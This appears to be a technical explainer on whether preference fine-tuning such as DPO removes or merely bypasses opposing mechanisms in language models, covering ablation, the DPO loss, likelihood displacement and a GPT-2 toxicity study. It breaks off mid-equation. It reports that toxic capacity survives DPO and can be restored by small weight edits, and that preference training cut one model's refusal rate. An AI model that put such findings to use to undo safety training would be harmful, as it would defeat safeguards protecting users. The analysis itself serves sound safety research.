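# Whether preference fine-tuning removes opposing internal mechanisms in language models or only weakens them

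## What it would mean to remove an opposing mechanism

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. Developers collect judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another, then adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) until it favours the better kind. They use it to make models less toxic, better at summarising, or more faithful to a document they are given. The effect on behaviour is easy to observe, but the effect on the model's internals is harder to establish, because a model usually contains some parts that push towards the favoured response and others that push away from it, and a change in either can produce the same change in behaviour.

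Preference fine-tuning could delete the mechanisms that oppose the trained behaviour, shrink them, leave them intact but idle, or leave them running while other mechanisms grow strong enough to outweigh them. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the trained behaviour, because an unusual prompt can reactivate an idle mechanism but not a deleted one.

### How a transformer arrives at its next word

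Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Every later part of the network adds its output to that vector, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream. In the Llama-style model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position and passes through 32 layers.

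Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which is a bank of simple units called neurons. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one, while the MLP works on the current position alone. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

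Transformer components add their outputs to a shared residual stream, and nothing in the architecture prevents those outputs from opposing each other. One head can add a vector that raises the logit of "Mary" while a head in the next layer adds one that lowers it, and the prediction depends on the total. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what an earlier layer put there. On this view, components that cancel one another are an ordinary part of how transformers work.

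For MLP neurons there is a more detailed account. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat each neuron as a pair of vectors, a key *k* and a value *v*. The match between the residual stream *x* and the key sets a coefficient

*m* = σ(*x* · *k*),

where σ is a simple function that turns poor matches into zero or something close to it. The neuron then adds *m* times *v* to the stream. The key decides how strongly the neuron fires, and the value is what it writes.

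To test the idea, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. A key in layer 13 responded to text that broke off partway through a time range, and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. The results for the values were weaker. In the upper layers, the token that a value favoured most matched the actual next word of its key's top passage up to about 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still low. In the lower layers, the match rate was close to zero. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the key-value account as one interpretation of these layers, which seems the right level of confidence.

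In the same experiments, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and the rest contributed nothing. A neuron whose output is unwanted can therefore stay inactive through a long series of tests, so its inactivity doesn't show that it has been removed.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, use the key-value account to work out what one neuron does to one token. When the neuron adds *m v* to the stream, it multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by exp(*e* · *m v*), where *e* is the vector for that token. Now take two candidate tokens, A and B, and suppose that people prefer A. Dividing one expression by the other cancels the normalising constant, and the neuron turns out to shift the log-odds of A over B by

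*m* × (*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>) · *v*.

This leaves out the rescaling that real models apply before the unembedding and any response from later components. If the product is negative, the neuron pushes against A. Training can change the product by changing the key, the value, or the stream that reaches the neuron. In the last case, the neuron's own weights need not change.

### Why a capable model can still answer badly

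The older form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to people's judgements, then train the language model to score well on it, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO takes a lot of compute and can be unstable, which *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives as the motive for later methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model.

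Often the model could already produce the preferred response before preference fine-tuning. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish between behaviour a model can reach and behaviour it expresses reliably. They cite earlier work in which a small amount of instruction data was enough to bring out high-quality answers. They also cite studies of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where training improved the success rate of a single attempt but the untrained model could do better when it had many attempts.

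If a model choosing between two answers gives the preferred one a logit 1 lower than the other, softmax assigns the preferred answer a probability of about 27%. That answer will appear at least once in ten samples about 96% of the time, but it will never appear if the application always takes the most likely answer, as many do.

Zhang and colleagues propose that competition inside the model explains cases like this. In their account, the model has a computation that supports the preferred answer, but other components outweigh it. The hypothesis can't explain everything that preference fine-tuning does, since a model that never learned a fact has no knowledge of it to express. Where the hypothesis does apply, training can succeed by strengthening the support for the preferred answer or by reducing the opposition to it.

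### What counts as opposing

The preference margin is the model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the alternative. For a one-word answer, it can be measured as the difference between two logits. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John is handing a drink to someone, so that the right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and the model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. But two of the attention heads with the largest direct effects on the margin reduced it, because they lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to.

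An opposing component is an attention layer, attention head, MLP layer or MLP neuron whose normal output lowers the preference margin, either on one input or on average. A supporting component raises it. Both labels depend on the preference in question, and neither implies that the component is faulty.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the two heads in GPT-2 small might help the model hedge, so that its loss is smaller when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later studied one of them on ordinary web text and found a more specific role. When earlier layers predict that a word from the context will appear again, the head lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. On the name task the head lowers the right answer's logit, but across general text it improves the model's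 predictions. Removing such a head altogether to satisfy a narrow preference would therefore make those general predictions worse.

A supporting head can just as easily look like an opposing one. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports heads whose output strongly lowers the logit of a repeated name in models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Their direct contributions to that logit were −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27. The repeated name was the wrong answer, so suppressing it helped the right one.

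A mean effect near zero can also hide large effects on individual inputs. Zhang and colleagues measured attention layers in the language model Llama-3-8B on questions where a supplied passage contradicts what the model has memorised, with the passage's answer as the preferred one. Layer 14 had a mean effect of +0.072 on the margin, but its effect was above +0.5 on 40% of the inputs and below −0.5 on 29%, so it supported the preference on some questions and opposed it on others. The unit a study measures also matters, because a layer contains many heads, which can have different signs from the layer as a whole.

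### Ablation, patching and probes

Ablation means switching a component off and measuring what changes. If the margin rises when a component is switched off, the component was opposing the preference on that input. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that this usually puts a network in a state that never occurred in training. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and pointed out that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may depend on the average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of texts and so removes only what varies between inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the component's outputs on other inputs and averages the resulting effects.

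Activation patching replaces a component's activation (its output on a particular input) with one from another run or model, then lets the rest of the computation proceed. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), putting activations from a successful run into a failing one shows what restores a behaviour, while the opposite swap shows what breaks it. Patching compares an activation with its replacement, whereas ablation tests the effect of removing it. If an imported activation raises the margin, it is better for the preference than the original, but keeping the original might still have been better than removing it.

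A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect some property of the text. Lee and colleagues trained one on GPT-2 medium's final-layer residual stream to recognise toxic comments, using a dataset of 561,808 comments, and it classified held-out comments with 94% accuracy. A probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it can't show on its own that the model uses that information to generate text.

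Ablation has a further weakness because models self-repair, meaning that other components change what they do when one is switched off. GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the right name into the output only when the heads that normally do so are switched off. The opposing heads also react, because some opposition occurs only in response to the mechanism it opposes. When McDougall and colleagues switched off the main name-copying heads, the two opposing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation, largely because they no longer had a confident copy to suppress.

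### Five routes to the same margin

In an invented example, a model has one supporting component, which adds 2 to the preference margin, and one opposing component, which subtracts 3. The margin is −1, so the model leans towards the wrong response. After preference fine-tuning, the margin is +2. If there are only two candidate answers, the probability of the preferred one has risen from 27% to 88%.

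We can illustrate what training might have done by treating the opposing component as a single neuron. If its coefficient is 1.5 and its value vector contributes −2 per unit of coefficient, the neuron's total contribution is −3.

- **Removed.** The opposing effect is gone on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. The value vector might no longer favour either response, for instance, so that the neuron does nothing to the margin even when it fires.
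- **Weakened.** The effect is still there but smaller. The value's push against the preferred response shrinks to a third of its former size, so the neuron now subtracts 1, and a modest gain in support supplies the rest.
- **Outweighed.** The neuron subtracts 3 exactly as before. The supporting component has grown from 2 to 5.
- **Changed in sign.** The value vector now points the other way with respect to this preference, and the neuron adds 1. Support can even fall a little and the margin still reaches +2.
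- **Bypassed.** The weights that produce the opposing effect are intact, but on the prompts in the test the residual stream no longer matches the neuron's key. The coefficient is zero and so is the effect. On a prompt that does match the key, the neuron subtracts 3 again.

| Outcome | Support | Opposing component | Margin | Margin with the opposing component switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +2 | −3 | −1 | +2 |
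| Removed | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Weakened | +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| Outweighed | +5 | −3 | +2 | +5 |
| Changed in sign | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Bypassed, on the tested prompts | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Bypassed, where the component still fires | +2 | −3 | −1 | +2 |

All five cases give +2 on the tested prompts, so the model's answers alone can't distinguish them. Ablation can distinguish weakening, outweighing and a change of sign from one another and from the other two cases, but it gives the same result for removal and bypassing. The effects of those two differ only when the inputs change, and nobody can test every input, so removal is much harder to establish than any of the alternatives. Evidence from the weights can help, because if the neuron's value no longer pushes against the preferred response, the choice of prompts matters less. Even then, another component may now be opposing that response.

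The term "bypassing" comes from Lee and colleagues, who used it to describe what they observed when DPO made GPT-2 medium less toxic.

Real models are more complicated than the example in at least three ways. First, effects don't always add up. Zhang and colleagues warn that switching off two components together can have a different effect from the sum of switching off each alone, because the components downstream recompute their outputs. Second, support and opposition may be linked. If an opposing head responds to confident predictions, as the copy-suppressing heads do, training that raises support from 2 to 5 could also strengthen the opposition. Third, the categories overlap. If a neuron's weights are unchanged but its key matches the stream half as well as before, the neuron is weakened on the tested prompts but may be at full strength on others, so it is partially bypassed. A model has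 thousands of components, and one round of training could bypass some, weaken others and leave many opposing effects in place, as Zhang and colleagues found after DPO.

The five outcomes still lead to different predictions, listed in the table below. The predictions about further training are the most speculative. They assume that later training no longer rewards the preference, and they rely on an inference from the example that an effect should return with less training if its machinery survives than if the model has to learn it again.

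| Outcome | Weights | Activations | Ablation of the component | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | The component's own weights change enough to end the opposing effect | No output against the preference on any input, familiar or not | No change in the margin anywhere | Opposition returns slowly, since the model has to relearn it |
| Weakened | Partial change in the component or in what feeds it | Smaller output against the preference | Margin rises a little (+1 in the example) | Opposition regrows from what is left, faster than after removal |
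| Bypassed | The component's weights stay almost the same; changes lie upstream | Quiet on the tested prompts, strong on prompts that still match | No change on the tested prompts; a large rise (+3) where the component fires | Opposition can return quickly, because a shift in the stream is enough |
| Outweighed | The component's weights stay the same; supporting components change | Same opposing output as before, with larger supporting output | Large rise on the tested prompts (+3) | The old behaviour returns once the extra support wears away, with no change in the opposing component |
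| Changed in sign | The component's output weights, or the inputs that steer it, change direction relative to the preference | Output now favours the preferred response | Margin falls (−1) | If the change reverses, the model loses support and regains opposition together (a margin of −2, lower than before training) |

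## What the training objective asks of a model's internals

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. The formula for the loss therefore determines which changes training favours and which it leaves open. The formula for DPO is short enough to work through by hand.

### How hard each pair pulls

For one prompt and two responses, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss as

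*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log( π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) ) − log( π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*) ) ] ).

- *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>w</sub> the preferred response and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one.
- π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to the whole response *y*. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens.
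- π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the same probability under the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model.
- *β* is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Lee and colleagues used 0.1 in their toxicity experiment.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). (In the account of neurons above, the same letter stood for a different function.)

The four log-probabilities regroup into two preference margins. Write *M*<sub>θ</sub> for log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) − log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*), write *M*<sub>ref</sub> for the same difference under the reference model, and call Δ = *M*<sub>θ</sub> − *M*<sub>ref</sub> the gain in margin. The loss is then just −log σ(*β*Δ). The derivative of −log σ(*z*) is −σ(−*z*), so the chain rule gives

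d*L*/dΔ = −*β* σ(−*β*Δ).

Since *M*<sub>ref</sub> never changes, each pair pulls its own margin upwards with a strength of *β*σ(−*β*Δ). With *β* at 0.1, the sigmoid is 0.5 at a gain of 0, about 0.12 at a gain of 20 and about 0.007 at a gain of 50. At a gain of 50, the pair pulls about 1/75 as strongly as it did at the start. These gains look large only because the margin is summed over tokens. Spread evenly over a 200-token response, a gain of 20 is 0.1 per token.

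At the first step the gain is zero for every pair, so DPO gives equal weight to pairs the starting model already ranks correctly and pairs it gets wrong. As a pair's gain grows, its weight falls toward zero but never becomes negative, so a pair with a large gain has almost no influence on the model's parameters.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) models training as ending when the pull drops below a threshold *τ*, which represents the combined effect of gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and a finite run. The gain at that point is (1/*β*) log(*β*/*τ* − 1). Kruzhilov's fits for one set-up put *τ* at about 0.0006, which would mean a gain of about 51 when *β* is 0.1. This estimate assumes plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the steps may shrink less than the formula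 implies.

### Sharing a gain among a hundred components

The loss depends on the weights only through the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so removing an opposing mechanism and outweighing it can give the same loss, just as they can give the same answers. Whether training removes the mechanism or outweighs it depends on the path the weights take from their starting values.

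Suppose the margin on a one-word answer is the sum of contributions from 100 components. Fifty add 0.10 each and fifty subtract 0.12 each, so the margin is −1. Raising any contribution by 0.01 raises the margin by 0.01, whether that contribution was positive or negative, so each component receives the same upward push. If training raises the margin by 4 and the components share the gain equally, each contribution rises by 0.04.

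| | Each of 50 supporting components | Each of 50 opposing components | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +0.10 | −0.12 | −1 |
| Gain of 4, shared equally | +0.14 | −0.08 | +3 |
| Gain of 4, all from extra support | +0.18 | −0.12 | +3 |
| Gain of 4, all from reduced opposition | +0.10 | −0.04 | +3 |
| Gain of 12, shared equally | +0.22 | 0 | +11 |
| Gain of 20, shared equally | +0.30 | +0.08 | +19 |

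With equal shares, total opposition falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and all fifty opposing components still oppose the preference. The three rows with a gain of 4 have the same loss.

The loss has no term that drives an opposing contribution to zero or stops it there. If training continues to a gain of 20, the opposing contributions become supporting ones. They remain opposing but weaker only if training ends, or the gradient fades, before the gain reaches 12. At a gain of 4, the sigmoid factor in the gradient is still 0.40 if *β* is 0.1, so something other than a fading gradient would have to end training. If *β* is 1, the factor has already fallen to 0.02.

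The example also assumes that contributions add without interacting, that they respond equally to training, and that only one prompt matters. In real models, the same update changes some components more than others. A neuron's contribution is its coefficient *m* times its value vector. The gradient on that vector is therefore proportional to *m*, and one step of plain gradient descent changes the contribution in proportion to *m*². A few strongly firing opposing neurons could reach zero or change sign while hundreds of weakly firing ones barely change. A neuron that doesn't fire on any training prompt receives almost no gradient, so its opposing contribution on other prompts can remain unchanged.

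Developers can also restrict which weights training may change. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares models fine-tuned by training only small additions to the attention layers' matrices. In such a model, an opposing MLP neuron keeps its original weights, and training can affect it only by changing the residual stream that reaches it.

The theory behind DPO gives a related reason not to expect removal. Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss from an RLHF problem whose ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the response's reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. As long as rewards are finite, any response that was possible before training remains possible under this solution. This result describes outputs and doesn't determine what happens to the internals, but a model that could no longer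 produce the rejected response would have changed more than the objective requires.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely too

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the other, even if both become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. It occurred even when they ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

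The geometry of the token vectors explains how this can happen. For one-token answers, the margin is (*e*<sub>w</sub> − *e*<sub>l</sub>) · *h*, where *e*<sub>w</sub> and *e*<sub>l</sub> are the two tokens' vectors and *h* is the final residual stream. Razin and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that training adjusts *h* directly, in which case it moves *h* along *e*<sub>w</sub> − *e*<sub>l</sub>. The subtraction cancels what the vectors for "No" and "Never" share, and the resulting direction may align better with the vector for "Yes" than with the one for "No".

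The same effect can weaken safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the drop to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations. Filtering out those pairs prevented the drop more effectively than adding a term to the training loss that rewards the preferred response.

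Displacement makes it harder to classify components as supporting or opposing. A component that lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3 adds 2 to the margin, so it counts as supporting. But it also makes the preferred response less likely, and the lost probability may go to a response worse than either.

### How the other objectives differ

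All the common preference objectives score a model by its outputs, and none has a term for an internal component. They differ in which responses they act on and in when they stop changing the model.

| Method | Trains on | Tie to the starting model | When the push weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs of responses | Reference model inside the margin | As the gain over the reference model grows |
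| SimPO | Pairs of responses | None | As the model's own margin passes a target |
| ORPO | Pairs of responses | None | The comparison term weakens as the gap widens, but a second term keeps raising the preferred response |
| KTO | Single responses labelled good or bad | Reference model | As good responses rise and bad ones fall relative to the reference model |
| PPO | The model's own samples, scored by a reward model | Penalty subtracted from the reward | As the penalty offsets further gains in reward |
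| GRPO | Groups of the model's own samples | Optional penalty in the objective | As the samples in a group come to score alike |

SimPO's pull is *β*σ(*γ* − *βm*), in Kruzhilov's notation, where *m* is the model's own margin and *γ* is a constant. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin gets a weak pull from the first step, whereas DPO would start it at full strength. SimPO should therefore concentrate its changes on pairs where the opposing mechanisms currently prevail.

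KTO and ORPO make displacement less likely. KTO treats each response separately, so it pushes up the probability of a good response directly. ORPO adds its comparison of the two responses to ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the preferred response.

PPO and GRPO train on samples from the current model, which limits how thoroughly they can suppress a bad response. GRPO scores each sample against the average of its group. Once a bad response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a group of eight samples contains it less than 0.1% of the time, so nearly every group has no bad response to penalize, even if the mechanism behind it is intact. DPO keeps training on the rejected response from its dataset however unlikely that response has become, though the updates shrink. These differences are measurable in the models' activations, but none of the methods directly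 rewards removing a mechanism.

### Whether the KL constraint holds the weights in place

Lee and colleagues found that DPO barely changed the weights of GPT-2 medium. They suggested that a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term was responsible, because it discourages each weight from shifting far. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, also called KL regularisation the likely cause of the small changes they saw, but neither group tested this explanation.

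The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In RLHF, developers maximise the reward minus *β* times the divergence between the trained model's distribution over responses and the reference model's. The penalty applies to outputs, which can stay fixed while weights change. For example, swapping two neurons in an MLP layer of GPT-2 medium, keys and values together, would change more than 4,000 weights, but the divergence from the original model would be exactly zero.

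Small weight changes can also have large effects on outputs. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) compared the weight changes in released DPO models with random changes of the same size. The DPO changes moved the outputs between 378 and 22,570 times as much, as measured by a local approximation to the KL divergence. A limit on KL restricts movement in such sensitive directions but lets the weights move far in less sensitive ones.

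DPO's version of the constraint is weaker still. PPO's penalty counteracts drift from the reference model, but DPO uses that model only as the baseline for measuring the gain, and training on a pair keeps increasing the gain however large it becomes. IPO, a variant with the loss (Δ − 1/(2*β*))², reduces the gain once it exceeds 1/(2*β*).

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for a link between KL and weight changes. It argues that when a model learns from its own samples, each update can change the output distribution only slightly, even without an explicit KL penalty, and that this limits how far the weights move. The paper studies reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so its argument doesn't carry over directly to DPO on a fixed dataset.

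Experiments that vary the KL constraint give little support to the idea that it keeps weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with and without KL regularisation. Training left 69.8% of weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. Released models trained with SimPO and ORPO, which have no KL term, also kept most of their weights unchanged, while some DPO models trained on unfamiliar data kept fewer than 8% unchanged. The comparison of released models is weaker evidence because their other settings also differ. Counting changed weights also doesn't show how far they moved.

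Kruzhilov varied *β* in direct preference optimization (DPO) on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's divergence from its starting point peaked at an intermediate *β*, although the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a larger *β* as keeping a model closer to that point. The divergence was 0.83 per token when *β* was 0.002 and 0.54 when *β* was 0.01, and the model hardly moved at the smallest values. Lowering *β* loosened the constraint but also shrank the updates, because *β* multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov measured the model's outputs, so the results don't show what happened to its weights.

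Learning rate and training length are a simpler explanation. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 and batches of four, and stopped after about 6,000 pairs, or roughly 1,500 updates. Their optimiser, RMSprop, moves a weight by about the learning rate at each update. Even if every update moved it in the same direction, a typical weight could have moved only about 0.0015, with or without a KL constraint.

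Rounding can make the changes even smaller. Many training runs store weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with so little precision that a small update can leave a weight unchanged. Shiromani found that rounding froze 99% of the weights in a small Qwen model at a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, but only 36–46% at a rate 100 times higher. At the lower learning rates, the same recipe moved the model between 1.5 and 14 times as far when it kept a 32-bit copy of the weights. Zhu and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate made most of the apparently untouched weights change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main control on how many weights change in reinforcement learning.

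It is less clear whether training length matters. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues tracked, the share of unchanged weights fell early and then levelled off near 80%.

On this evidence, small learning rates and short runs explain the small weight changes better than the KL constraint does. A direct test would vary *β* in DPO, hold the size and number of updates fixed, and measure how much each component's weights change. Until someone runs it, the near-identical weights in GPT-2 medium are better treated as a result of that training run than as something the DPO loss guarantees.

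## Comparing weights before and after training

The most direct way to check whether training removed a mechanism is to subtract the old weights from the new ones. Removing a mechanism at its source should change a neuron's key or value, while bypassing or outweighing it should not. Lee and colleagues made this comparison on GPT-2 medium, and much of the later work on removal starts from their findings.

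### Finding the neurons that write toxic words

When the preferred response is non-toxic, neurons that promote toxic words are opposing components. Lee and colleagues searched for them with their toxicity probe, which amounts to a single direction in the residual stream. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, each with one value vector, for a total of 98,304. They ranked these vectors by cosine similarity with the probe's direction (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular, −1 opposite) and kept the top 128. Other cut-offs gave similar results.

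Each vector's products with the token vectors show which words it promotes most, and the set covers several kinds of hostile language. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words. One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

Lee and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. They gave the model 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic continuations and scored the results with Perspective API, an automated toxicity classifier. The original model averaged 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of neuron 770's value vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245. But they chose the multiple, so the experiment doesn't show how much toxicity the neuron normally contributes.

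### Training the toxicity away

For the DPO data, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred one in each pair was GPT-2's most likely continuation. The rejected one came from PPLM, which shifts a model's activations towards a chosen attribute as it generates text, in this case the probe's toxic direction. They stopped training when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved.

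After DPO, toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.34, so general ability declined only slightly. Toxic words remained in the model's predictions. For the prompt "So I'm starting to think she's full of", a swear word went from the most likely next token to the third most likely.

The same probe identified the toxic neurons and steered the rejected continuations. DPO therefore trained against text that was toxic along the direction that defined those neurons, which may have given them a larger role than human-written toxic text would have.

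Training barely changed the weights. Every parameter, including the token vectors, the attention heads, and the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. The average norm difference was below 0.00001 everywhere except in the unembedding matrix, where it was below 0.001. But when Lee and colleagues had both models generate 20 tokens from each of the toxic prompts, the most toxic neurons fired less in the trained model. Since these neurons' own weights had barely changed, the most likely cause was a change in the residual stream that reached them.

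### How thousands of tiny changes can silence a neuron

Lee and colleagues define a neuron's activation region as the set of residual stream vectors that make the neuron fire. They propose that DPO adds an offset that moves the residual stream out of the activation regions of toxic neurons.

GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. If the match between the stream and a neuron's key is +1.2, the activation is 1.2 × 0.885, or about 1.06, so the neuron adds 1.06 copies of its toxic value vector to the stream. If the offset lowers the match to −0.3, the activation becomes −0.3 × 0.382, or about −0.11. The neuron now subtracts a little of the toxic vector, even though its own weights are unchanged. GELU never goes below about −0.17, so lowering the match further would gain almost nothing.

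To find where the offset came from, Lee and colleagues measured it just before the MLP in layer 19 and compared its direction with the change in every value vector in earlier layers. In the layers closer to layer 19, most value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, contrary to what they expected. GELU's small negative values explain this, because a negative activation reverses the direction of a value vector's contribution.

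1. DPO moves the value vector of an earlier neuron very slightly away from the direction of the offset.
2. On a toxic prompt that neuron is inactive, so its activation is a small negative number.
3. The negative activation reverses the change in the value vector, and the neuron now adds a sliver in the direction of the offset.
4. Thousands of other inactive neurons do the same, and the slivers accumulate in the residual stream.
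5. By the time the stream reaches layer 19 it no longer matches the toxic neuron's key, and the neuron stays quiet.

Many small weight changes can add up to a large enough offset, as an example with invented figures shows. Numbering starts at layer 0, so 19 layers and 77,824 neurons come before the MLP in layer 19. If each of those neurons has an activation of −0.1 and its value vector moves by 0.0002 in the direction opposite to the offset, each contributes 0.00002 towards the offset, for a total of about 1.56. If the toxic neuron's key has length 1 and points directly against the offset, this total would lower the match from +1.2 to below −0.3. A perpendicular change of 0.0002 to a value vector of length 1 would leave its cosine similarity with the old vector at 0.99999998.

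The estimate is generous because it assumes that all neurons shift together and ignores how the layers in between affect the shift. The size of the change is at least plausible, since a vector of 1,024 weights could have moved by about 0.0003 if the reported 0.00001 is an average per weight.

Negative activations can explain why the value vectors moved backward. A value vector's gradient scales with its neuron's activation, so when the activation is negative, gradient descent moves the vector away from the direction in which the residual stream must shift to reduce the loss. So many neurons changed probably because the optimiser, RMSprop, can move inactive neurons about as far as strongly active ones.

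Lee and colleagues contrast this spread-out change with earlier work on ordinary fine-tuning with synthetic tasks, where models learned localised "wrappers" in their late layers. However, their evidence for the offset's origin is only a correlation between directions. A stronger test would put the old value vectors back into the earlier layers of the trained model and check whether the toxicity returned.

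### What restoring the toxicity shows

A small change to a few neurons in the DPO-trained model raised its toxicity to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. This is strong evidence that the capacity to write toxic text was intact, because a model that had lost the relevant value vectors, or the later computation that turns them into words, would have needed retraining to become toxic again.

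The restoration is much weaker evidence about what DPO did, because an edit can restore a behaviour without reversing the change that suppressed it. In the invented model from earlier, training raised support from 2 to 5 and left the opposition at 3, for a margin of +2. An edit that raises the opposition to 6 returns the margin to −1, its value before training, although training never changed the opposing component. The restoration therefore can't show that quieting those few neurons was DPO's whole effect, and *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* later attributed only 31.8% of the effect to deactivating toxic neurons.

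The version of the paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024 adds results for Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, and they are less tidy. DPO lowered its toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, again with every parameter's cosine similarity above 0.99. Neurons in Llama-2 have two keys, and the activation is a product,

*m* = σ(*x* · *k*<sub>1</sub>) × (*x* · *k*<sub>2</sub>).

The first factor acts as a gate, so the neuron contributes almost nothing when that factor is near zero. After DPO, both factors were smaller for the most toxic neurons. In GPT-2, Lee and colleagues had seen earlier value vectors shift to produce an offset, but they did not see that here, so it is still unclear what made the factors shrink.

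Small edits to the Llama-2 model brought toxicity back only to 0.217 or 0.244, reversing between 36% and 48% of DPO's reduction. Llama-2's toxic capacity may be spread over more neurons than the edits reached, or DPO may also have made changes that editing those neurons can't undo. Either way, the claim that the mechanism survived intact rests mainly on results from GPT-2 medium.

### Updates that act mostly on unsafe prompts

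Cosine similarity measures how far the weights moved. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied what that movement does. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each prompt combines a task with some text to perform it on. Neither part is unsafe on its own, but some combinations are, just as "design a bomb" is harmful and "design a cycle" is not. After the models learned to follow instructions, the researchers trained them to answer unsafe combinations with a null token, which represented a refusal. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and an unlearning method that also makes the unwanted answer less likely.

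Write Δ*W* for the new weight matrix minus the old one. For any input *x*, the new matrix produces

*W*<sub>new</sub> *x* = *W*<sub>old</sub> *x* + Δ*W* *x*,

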